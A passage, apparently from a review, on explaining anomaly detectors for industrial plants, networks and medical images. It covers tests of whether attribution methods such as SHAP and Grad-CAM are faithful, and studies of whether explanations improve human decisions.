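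The researchers averaged the scores over the 50 seconds after each alarm. On attacks that changed several components of the treatment plant, the new method's AvgRank was 0.154, compared with 0.189 for SHAP and 0.201 for LEMNA, but the detector had caught only eight such attacks. Across all the attacks on that plant, SHAP was best at 0.291, and no method put an attacked component first more than 7% of the time. In the distribution plant, tested only with attacks on single components, SHAP put the right one first 71% of the time and the new method 56%. Results differ so much between the plants that a supplier's figure from one plant is a poor guide to how well the method will work in another.

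This method also starts from the alarm, so it doesn't solve the timing problem. The 2026 work by Shi et al. could help indirectly by showing engineers whether a detector's description of normal operation, its error signal or its threshold is at fault. But Shi and colleagues tested how well the detectors separate attacks from normal operation and didn't try to locate the attacked component.

A high detection rate does not show that a system's explanations are correct. Researchers at the University of Bristol added SHAP, LIME and two other explanation methods to a pair of anomaly detectors. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* reports that the detectors together caught all but one of 41 attacks on the treatment plant, but that count would be the same if the explanations had pointed to the wrong valve every time. The university announced that the team was also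 developing a score for the "perceived correctness" of the explanations, which sounds like a measure of plausibility. *GiBy* (2025), also from work at Bristol, presents a detector that responds within milliseconds and identifies the sensors and actuator states behind each alarm. Its headline accuracy of 97.72% is for detecting attacks, not for identifying those sensors and states.

### Checking explanations of machine faults

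Worn machines offer another way to check an explanation, because some faults produce vibrations at frequencies that engineers can calculate in advance. In a ball bearing, balls roll between an inner ring that turns with the shaft and an outer ring that stays still. If the outer ring has a small pit, each ball hits it in passing, and the number of hits per second is

f(outer) = (n / 2) × r × (1 − d/D)

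where n is the number of balls, r is the number of shaft turns per second, d is the diameter of a ball, and D is the diameter of the circle on which the balls' centres lie. For a pit in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus. (Both formulas assume that the balls press straight outwards.) With nine balls, a shaft turning 30 times a second and d/D equal to 0.2, a damaged outer ring produces 108 hits a second and a damaged inner ring 162.

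An engineer can therefore write down the expected frequency, 108 Hz, before looking at the explanation. If a detector flags a bearing with a damaged outer ring and the attribution concentrates at 108 Hz and its multiples, the explanation has found the right part. If it concentrates at 50 Hz, the frequency of the mains supply in much of the world, the detector may have learned to recognise electrical hum in the recordings of faulty machines. The attribution could also be wrong, and the engineer can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the detector or the attribution is at fault.

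The check has to allow for a small difference between the real and calculated frequencies, because the balls slip a little. Each hit also makes the housing ring, often at several thousand hertz, and an attribution may highlight that ringing. Such an attribution would be faithful, but the pitch of the ringing depends on the housing and can be the same for both kinds of damage. Engineers therefore usually measure how often the ringing swells and fades, which recovers the 108 or 162 hertz. An explanation will be more useful for diagnosis if the detector receives this processed signal as its input. To check explanations of faults without a known frequency, engineers have to damage test machines deliberately or open up the flagged ones.

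Ahangar and colleagues applied SHAP to an anomaly detector for machine sounds and interpreted the influential features as signs of physical faults. They aimed to interpret the explanations, not to score them. An expert with enough features to choose from can usually think of a physical cause for some of them, so correctly predicting an influential frequency in advance would be much stronger evidence.

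### Why network alerts are harder to act on

If an explanation names a sensor, a plant operator can send someone to check its reading against a gauge. Many network detectors instead use calculated statistics, such as how much packet sizes varied over the past minute (packets are the small units in which networks carry data). An analyst who learns that this statistic raised the score still doesn't know which computer to disconnect.

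DeepAID, which Dongqi Han and colleagues presented in 2021, explains security anomalies with a kind of counterfactual. For the few features that matter, it gives the analyst a normal value to compare with the suspicious one. But if the features are obscure statistics, the analyst still has to work out what they mean.

Wei, Li and colleagues, in *XNIDS*, argue that earlier methods, including LEMNA, don't suit network detectors. LEMNA assumes that neighbouring features have similar weights, but the fields for TCP and UDP, two ways of sending data, sit side by side in the input although a packet can't use both. The detector's score also depends on earlier packets, and most methods alter only the current one. XNIDS handles this as follows:

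1. Find a short stretch of recent traffic that gives almost the same score as the full history. The program doubles the stretch if the score is too far off and halves it if the score is close enough.
2. Remove the packets of one computer or one protocol at a time, and leave them out if the score hardly changes.
3. Create altered copies of the remaining packets, with more copies of the recent ones.
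4. Fit a simple model that selects a few groups of related fields, and then a few fields within each group.

The program then turns the selected fields into rules for a firewall or similar tool. If each rule matched only one connection, the rules would be too narrow and the network team would soon have thousands of them. Blocking all TCP traffic would stop the attack, but it would also stop most of the company's work. XNIDS therefore lets the team set the scope of the rules and add security constraints. Wei and colleagues tested it with four detectors and report that its explanations were more faithful, shorter and more stable than those of earlier methods. They also report that it produced effective rules for four common defence tools.

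*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) aims to explain alerts in a way that fits what analysts already know. This could make the output much easier to use if it means translating statistics into familiar terms, but it could hide the detector's bad reasons for raising an alarm if it means favouring the reasons analysts expect.

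A firewall rule is the most direct way to act on an explanation, but it helps only if the alarm was real. In the earlier example, ten out of every eleven alarms were false. A program that turned every alarm into a rule would mostly block harmless traffic, even if each explanation correctly described why the detector raised the alarm.

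## Do explanations show what the model really used?

In the water-plant tests, Fung and colleagues knew which component the attackers had changed, so they could check whether an explanation led to it. Researchers have no correct answer to check against when they ask what a detector relied on. If they could already tell which inputs mattered inside a large network, they wouldn't need the explanation. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by working out what a faithful explanation would have to do and checking whether the explanation does it.

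### Scrambling the model's weights

A heat map that explains a model should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps do this. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a widely used image network, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers until nothing the network had learned was left. At each step they recomputed the heat maps and compared them with the originals.

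Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values as it passes them back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did too. Selvaraju and colleagues had used it to add fine detail to Grad-CAM's coarse patches, but much of that detail evidently came from the image rather than from anything the network had learned.

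In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a heat map of a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

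Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. A viewer who recognises the outline of a bird in such a map can easily conclude that the network recognised the bird too.

With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the picture appears in the result whatever the slopes are. But the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost at once. A display would hide this change if it showed only the size of each score, without separate colours for positive and negative.

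A method that fails this test is a poor choice for finding faults in a model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the network's weights to decide where to draw random dots would pass easily. Failures also need careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the comparison, and describes tasks on which guided backpropagation and plain gradients do equally well on modified checks. If every picture shows one object on an empty background, for instance, a sensible heat map has little to highlight except that object.

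### Removing the inputs that rank highest

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top ones should change the model's output quickly. In a deletion test, a program removes parts of an image from highest score to lowest and records the model's confidence after each step. For a faithful ranking, the average confidence across all steps (the area under the curve) should be low. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the top parts first, so a high average is better.

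However, an image always has something in every position, so "removing" a patch means putting something else there. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this choice matters. Their model sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts images into patches and calculates how strongly each should influence the others, so it can also run with some patches left out altogether. These are the average confidences in the deletion test for 116 scans, where lower is better:

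| Ranking | Patches painted black | Patches painted white | Filled with the scan's darkest value | Patches left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM barely differs from a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of it, looks slightly worse than random. When the program leaves the patches out, both are clearly better. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the patched images were unlike any the model had learned from. Random guessing among three answers would average about 0.33, which suggests that the black patches ruined the prediction almost immediately, wherever they were.

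Leaving patches out is the more convincing version of the test, and judging by that version, Grad-CAM reflects part of what this model used. But this is only one model, and it classified just 57% of the test scans correctly. Grad-CAM ties with Gradient Attention Rollout over the full test, but falls behind it if only the first 30% of the removals count.

A good explanation can also fail a deletion test when the evidence is spread out. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested two versions of Grad-CAM on photographs of diseased leaves. Removing the highlighted parts first left an average confidence of 0.356 or 0.340, higher than the 0.225 left by random removal. The disease covered much of the leaf, so plenty of diseased tissue remained after the program had cut out one compact region. The insertion test favoured the heat maps. It measures whether the highlighted region was enough for the model, whereas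 deletion measures whether the model needed that region.

Another remedy is to remove the top-ranked inputs and retrain the model, so that it is trained on data with those gaps. Poolpol and colleagues note that when Hooker and colleagues did this, several attribution methods did hardly better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different model. If the original relied on one sensor and a duplicate remains, the new model can use the duplicate and lose no accuracy, even though the explanation was right about the original model.

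Recent tests of security models have the same difficulty. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared the usual explanation methods with versions adapted to the rules of network protocols. Its faithfulness score replaces features with their average values and correlates the attributions with the effect on the detector's output. For LIME, this correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons, including all four with neural networks. For those networks, the average scores were:

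| Method | Usual version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

DeepLIFT explains a network by comparing its internal signals with those for a reference input. It moves from third place to second in the adapted version. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) used 2,000 records and another kind of network. In that study, DeepLIFT beat SHAP, and SHAP beat integrated gradients. A security team can't assume that a ranking of methods from one of these studies holds for its own detector.

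The adapted LIME's poor score doesn't prove that it is less faithful. The test replaces a feature with its average, which can create an impossible network record, so it may give lower scores to methods that avoid such records. SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave identical results on repeated runs, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

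### Planting a cue

An engineer can check explanations against a feature she planted herself. For example, she can add a small white square to the corner of every training scan that shows a bleed, then train a detector on these and unmarked healthy scans. If adding the square to healthy scans sharply raises their scores, the detector uses the square, and a faithful heat map of those scans should highlight the corner. Removing the square is also a fair deletion test, because the detector saw many scans without it during training.

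A heat map that misses the square is strong evidence against the method, but one that marks it shows only that the method can find small, bright cues in a fixed place. Real spurious cues can be harder to detect. The overall brightness of one hospital's X-rays, for example, has no location for a heat map to mark. The engineer also knew what to look for, while someone searching for an unknown cue has to recognize that a highlighted area is suspicious and avoid finding fault with a sound model.

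In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) left detectors of malicious Windows programs unchanged and added redundant features that the detectors certainly didn't use. As they added more, one version of SHAP shifted more and more of the credit to the unused features. The detectors' accuracy stayed the same, so the change came from the explanation alone.

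### Two sensors that always agree

For example, suppose a detector's score depends only on sensor A. Sensor B sits next to it on the same pipe and always gives the same reading as A. The average score is 0.10, but today both readings are high and the score is 0.90. To divide the rise of 0.80 between the two sensors, SHAP needs the scores the detector would give with only one of the readings, or with neither.

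*Interventional* SHAP fills in a missing reading from other records, whatever the known sensor shows. *Conditional* SHAP uses only values that fit the known reading. If B is high, A must be high too, so knowing B is as good as knowing A:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Score knowing neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score knowing only A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score knowing only B | 0.10 | 0.90 |
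| Score knowing both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Credit for A** | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **Credit for B** | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Both columns are correct Shapley values. The interventional values show which readings the detector's calculation uses, while the conditional values show how much information each reading gives about the score. A technician reading B's gauge does learn as much about the alarm as one reading A's. But an engineer who wants to know whether the detector would still work without sensor A needs the interventional values, and she will be badly misled if her software gives her conditional values without labeling them. A faithful explanation also requires the interventional values.

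Mohseni and colleagues prove the general rule for the conditional version. If m features carry the same information and the model uses only one of them, each gets

φ = (f(x) − E[f]) / m

where f(x) is the score and E[f] its average. With nine more copies of sensor A's reading, there would be eleven features including B, and A's credit would fall from 0.80 to about 0.07. Exact copies aren't necessary. If B is merely correlated with A, its credit is

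φ(B) = ½ × (E[f | B = b] − E[f])

where E[f | B = b] is the average score among records in which B has today's reading. In one plant, high readings on B may usually accompany high readings on A, and B gets positive credit. In another plant they may accompany low ones, and B's credit is negative, although the detector is the same and ignores B in both.

The interventional version can test the model on impossible combinations, such as the pump at full speed with no flow, but a conditional method isn't a safe alternative during an attack. If an attacker falsifies only sensor A, the two sensors disagree for the first time, so the method has no earlier records from which to estimate what usually goes with those readings.

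Retraining can also change which sensor a detector relies on, and developers who train it on both sensors don't control this. One training run may produce a detector that relies mostly on A, and the next an equally accurate one that relies mostly on B. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one detector and B first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same after retraining is wrong about one of them, unless it puts neither sensor first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this for correlated features in general. An operator may therefore see the top-ranked sensor change after a routine update even though nothing in the plant has changed.

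### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

In medical imaging, radiologists can outline the disease, which seems to provide the missing reference for checking explanations. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods this way on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew their own so that the researchers could measure how well people agree.

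The researchers used two measures. *Intersection over union* divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The *hit rate* is the share of cases in which the map's hottest pixel falls inside the reference outline. The same result can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. One heat map had an overlap of 0.078 but scored a hit, while a radiologist with an overlap of 0.682 chose a point just outside the outline and missed.

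Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was nearly 30% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where its overlap was 56% higher.

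The network recognised medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest pixel in the heat map landed on a device in only 36% of cases. The network may have relied on something else that tends to appear in X-rays of patients with devices, in which case the heat map would be faithful and the model would be at fault. Or the network may have used the device, and Grad-CAM's grid was too coarse to trace a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the model or the heat map is at fault. A network may also need only part of a finding, such as one edge of an enlarged heart. A map that marked only that edge would score badly even though it correctly showed what the network used.

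Some later figures are much higher. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 on 912 images. The few lesions that the heat maps missed or marked poorly were mostly under 3 millimetres across or had low contrast. But a tumour on a CT image is a different target from a tube on an X-ray, so the higher figures don't show that heat maps have become more faithful.

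Clinicians rated 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, at an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the review left out the errors, where a faithful map would have been most useful and might have looked least plausible. In the breast MRI study, most of the methods tied to a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, but their deletion scores differed substantially, so a radiologist couldn't have known which method to prefer by looking at the maps.

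Even a faithful heat map shows only which part of an image the model used. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays with that diagnosis also show a tube. If a map highlights the upper chest, the network may have responded to the edge of the lung or to the tube beside it. A radiologist sees the edge of the lung and assumes that the network used it too. A network that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. To test for this, an engineer can edit the tube out of some images and see whether the network's score for a collapsed lung falls.

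Attributions for malware have the same gap. One common input is byte entropy, which measures how random a file's contents look. It is high in compressed or encrypted files, which both criminals and ordinary software companies produce. A large attribution for entropy shows that it raised the score, but not whether the detector has learned a sign of malicious behaviour or a quirk of its training data.

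### When methods disagree

Without an answer key, a data scientist might run several methods and trust what they have in common. Of the 25 whom Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most looked at the top five to ten features, so one of the researchers' measures is

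feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Researchers compared six explanation methods. For a neural network that used seven features describing criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which five features mattered most, partly because any two lists of five drawn from seven features share at least three. On news sentences, which have many more features, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

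For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the regions they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues then showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

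Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. With the two machines on a production line, SHAP and integrated gradients gave different answers because they use different rules to divide the output among the features. "The most important feature" therefore has no single meaning, and a user who reads both lists as if it did will misunderstand at least one.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because two methods can share a flaw. Neither SHAP nor integrated gradients showed the combination that triggered the login alert. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree about them, which means developers can adjust how much the methods agree. Someone who controls a model or its inputs can also make its explanations misleading.

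### What some attributions can't reveal

Better software won't solve all of these problems. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024. It applies to methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline inputs X′:

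Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For a model made of separate curves, they therefore give

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(X′ⱼ)]

This formula depends on the curve's height at the actual input and its average height at the baseline, but not on the curve's shape near the actual input.

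Suppose a bearing is at 80 °C and the baseline is 40 °C. One detector's score rises by 0.01 per degree. A second detector's score rises by 0.02 per degree up to 70 °C and then falls by 0.02 per degree. Both scores are 0.40 higher at 80 °C than at 40 °C, so temperature gets an attribution of 0.40 in both cases. If the bearing cools to 75 °C, the first score falls by 0.05 and the second rises by 0.10. An operator who knows only the attribution can't predict whether cooling will lower or raise the score.

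The theorem covers any rule that looks at the attributions and answers a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the input, such as "Would a lower temperature reduce the score?" For every such rule,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is how often the rule returns yes when yes is correct, and specificity is how often it returns no when no is correct, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The two detectors have identical attributions, so the rule must return yes with the same probability, q, for both. Its sensitivity is then at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, so they add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also reaches.

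The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to include both kinds of curve, as neural networks easily are. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean SHAP fails on every network. But in the researchers' experiments, such methods often did little better than guessing. The result extends to other tasks, including finding out whether a model depends on a spurious feature such as a watermark.

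If the model is known to be linear, its curves are straight lines, and an attribution does reveal the slope. The plain gradient also correctly predicts the effect of a very small change. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete.

The engineer can also test the detector directly by changing its inputs. Running it once with the temperature set to 75 °C answers the question about the bearing. To test for a watermark, she can erase it from a few hundred images and measure how the scores change. Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model repeatedly can answer such precisely defined questions better than complicated attribution methods. The altered inputs still have to be realistic, and with dozens of sensors nobody can try every combination. An attribution may help her choose which changes to try first.

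## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

A faithful explanation can still fail to help, because an operator may misread it, have no time to read it, or find it so reassuring that she stops checking. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to give people cases with known answers and count their mistakes.

### Comparing with the right group

Suppose one group of people judges 60% of cases correctly working alone, a second group judges 75% correctly with an AI's output, and a third judges 76% correctly with the same output and an explanation. The output added 15 points and the explanation added only one, but a supplier could truthfully say that its AI with explanations raised accuracy by 16 points.

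Researchers have to include this AI-only condition and assign people to the groups at random. It also helps if each person works under only one condition, because someone who judges 20 cases with explanations may apply what she learned from them to the next 20 cases, which have none.

### Why an average gain can hide a loss

An explanation can affect people differently depending on whether the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability q,

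change in accuracy = q·g − (1 − q)·h

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI is right but lowers it by 20 points when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points, so a study would report an improvement. Yet people now make 20 more mistakes in every hundred cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases the human was there to catch.

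The formula fits a real experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half also read an explanation of the advice. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, so g was 4.7. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, so h was 2.3, although a drop that small could easily be chance. The formula gives a gain of about 3 points, which matches the gain the researchers found.

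The researchers found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People followed the AI somewhat more, and the AI was usually right. Even with explanations, they judged only about 65% of the cars correctly, fewer than if they had accepted the AI's advice every time.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that accuracy can rise simply because people follow the AI more often. Suppose an AI answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Someone who follows it 70% of the time, choosing at random when to do so, gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% right. If she follows it 90% of the time, still at random, she gets 66% right, even though she is no better at telling when the AI is wrong.

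Following the AI more often is a worse strategy when most of its alarms are false. In the earlier example with a million network events, only 9% of alarms were real. If explanations had the same effect there as in the car experiment, they would lower the analysts' accuracy by about 1.7 points. However, the formula counts all mistakes equally. Among the 1,099 alarms, the analysts would pursue about 5 more real attacks and 23 more false alarms, which most security teams would accept. A team therefore needs to know g and h separately, and how serious each kind of mistake is, to judge an explanation for a particular job.

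### What the pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks, researchers usually standardise the difference between two groups' average scores by dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 means one percentage point.

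Two meta-analyses have compared AI with explanations to the same AI without them. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found nine suitable articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found 27. Both covered only tasks in which people sort cases into classes and left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions.

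| Meta-analysis | Explained AI compared with | Sample | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | People without AI | 5,083 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI-only condition | 999 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | People without AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | AI-only condition | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

People clearly make better decisions with explained AI than with no AI, but nearly all of the benefit seems to come from the AI rather than the explanations. The 2022 analysis found no significant effect of explanations, though its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Haag had many more participants, enough to detect a gain from explanations. That gain would be about one percentage point if the standard deviation were 10 points.

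Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, the researchers dropped many participants from the analysis or didn't describe how they assigned people to groups. The added effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so they don't establish any benefit. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

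Haag also found no clear difference between types of explanation. Attributions had an added effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), similar examples 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Because the intervals overlap almost completely, these results don't show that only attributions work. The data are also too sparse to show that all three types are equally good.

Although the average effect is near zero, some explanations may help a lot and others may do real harm. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. A hospital or SOC therefore can't tell from the average whether the explanations it is buying will help or harm. Many of the experiments in the 2022 analysis used tasks far from an operator's work, such as judging whether a beer review is positive or guessing someone's income from census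 data.

Both analyses measured only accuracy. An explanation that saved an analyst 30 seconds per alarm without changing her accuracy would be useful, but it would count as having no effect. Some of the AI-only groups in Haag's analysis also saw the AI's confidence in its answer. This makes the comparison stricter for explanations, but it is fair for detectors that already output a probability.

### When people make the AI's answers worse

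*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks and shows both patterns:

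| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Simple arithmetic shows why this judgement matters:

team accuracy − AI accuracy = share of cases rightly overridden − share wrongly overridden

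In every hundred cases, people made 17 more right corrections than wrong ones with the birds, but 4 more wrong corrections than right ones with the hotel reviews.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, similarly prove that a team can beat both of its members only if each corrects enough of the other's errors. They also found a "dominance trap" in seven clinical data sets. When the AI is much stronger than the people using it, they may stop correcting it, so the team loses whatever they could have contributed. Human review may therefore fail to catch the rare mistakes of a very accurate detector.

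In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well combinations of people and AI performed. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because it mostly compares experiments that used explanations with other experiments that didn't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

### Do explanations help people who learn the right answers?

People might need practice to make use of an explanation. An analyst who learns whether each alarm was real could notice, for example, that alarms based mainly on an unusual country are nearly always false. Without such feedback, she has no way to learn which explanations should make her doubt an alarm.

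Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and recorded whether participants learned the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. These are the estimates of how the combination did against the better of its two members:

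| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they may have done better, but the interval for that estimate includes zero. The estimated difference between having and not having feedback alongside explanations is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

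Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve teamwork only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but their data can't prove it. None of the experiments assigned some people to receive feedback and others not, so the studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks, more motivated participants, or participants who performed better relative to the AI. The pattern held when the researchers checked, one at a time, the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. But they couldn't check unrecorded factors, and only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

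If feedback turns out to matter, some operators will get it much more easily than others. A radiologist can often look up what later scans showed, but a security analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out, so she mostly gets feedback on the alarms she pursued. Her team could partly make up for this by training her on old alerts whose outcomes are known.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

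According to one theory, people over-rely on AI because they take any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars. About half of them saw SHAP explanations of the AI's advice. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was wrong half the time.

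Over the twelve cases, participants abandoned a right answer for wrong advice an average of 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. Those who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and people with either attitude tended to accept more wrong advice. But among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent accepted less wrong advice. Explanations might therefore help people notice errors but make them less inclined to look for them.

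But the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured attitudes in a questionnaire afterwards, and participants who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent because they had followed it. The explanations had only a weak correlation (0.105) with switching to wrong answers, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The experiment therefore gives the theory modest support.

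Mishra and colleagues provide stronger evidence that people trust uninformative signs of quality. Their AI made one assessment of each car from its photographs and another from its specifications, then combined the two into its final advice. Half the participants saw the separate assessments as well as the final advice. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

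People still took agreement between the verdicts as a sign that the AI was right. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. By the accounting formula, the display raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the cars with agreeing verdicts, even though people caught a third fewer of the AI's errors. An operator who sees two explanation methods highlight the same sensor could also mistake their agreement for evidence that the AI is right.

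### Explanations that take too long to check

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Suppose an analyst can investigate an alert from scratch in five minutes. If its explanation lists 20 traffic statistics that would take her six minutes to verify, she has no reason to verify them. She can investigate the alert herself or accept the AI's verdict, and late in a long shift she may well accept it. But if the explanation is that the login came from a new country, she can check the user's travel calendar in a few seconds.

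This theory predicts that an explanation will reduce over-reliance only if checking it is much easier than doing the task. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, cites 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues that found people over-relied more when tasks were harder or explanations were more elaborate. Mishra and colleagues mention Fok and Weld's similar argument that explanations are most useful when people can use them to check the answer. This could account for the car experiment, where the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car.

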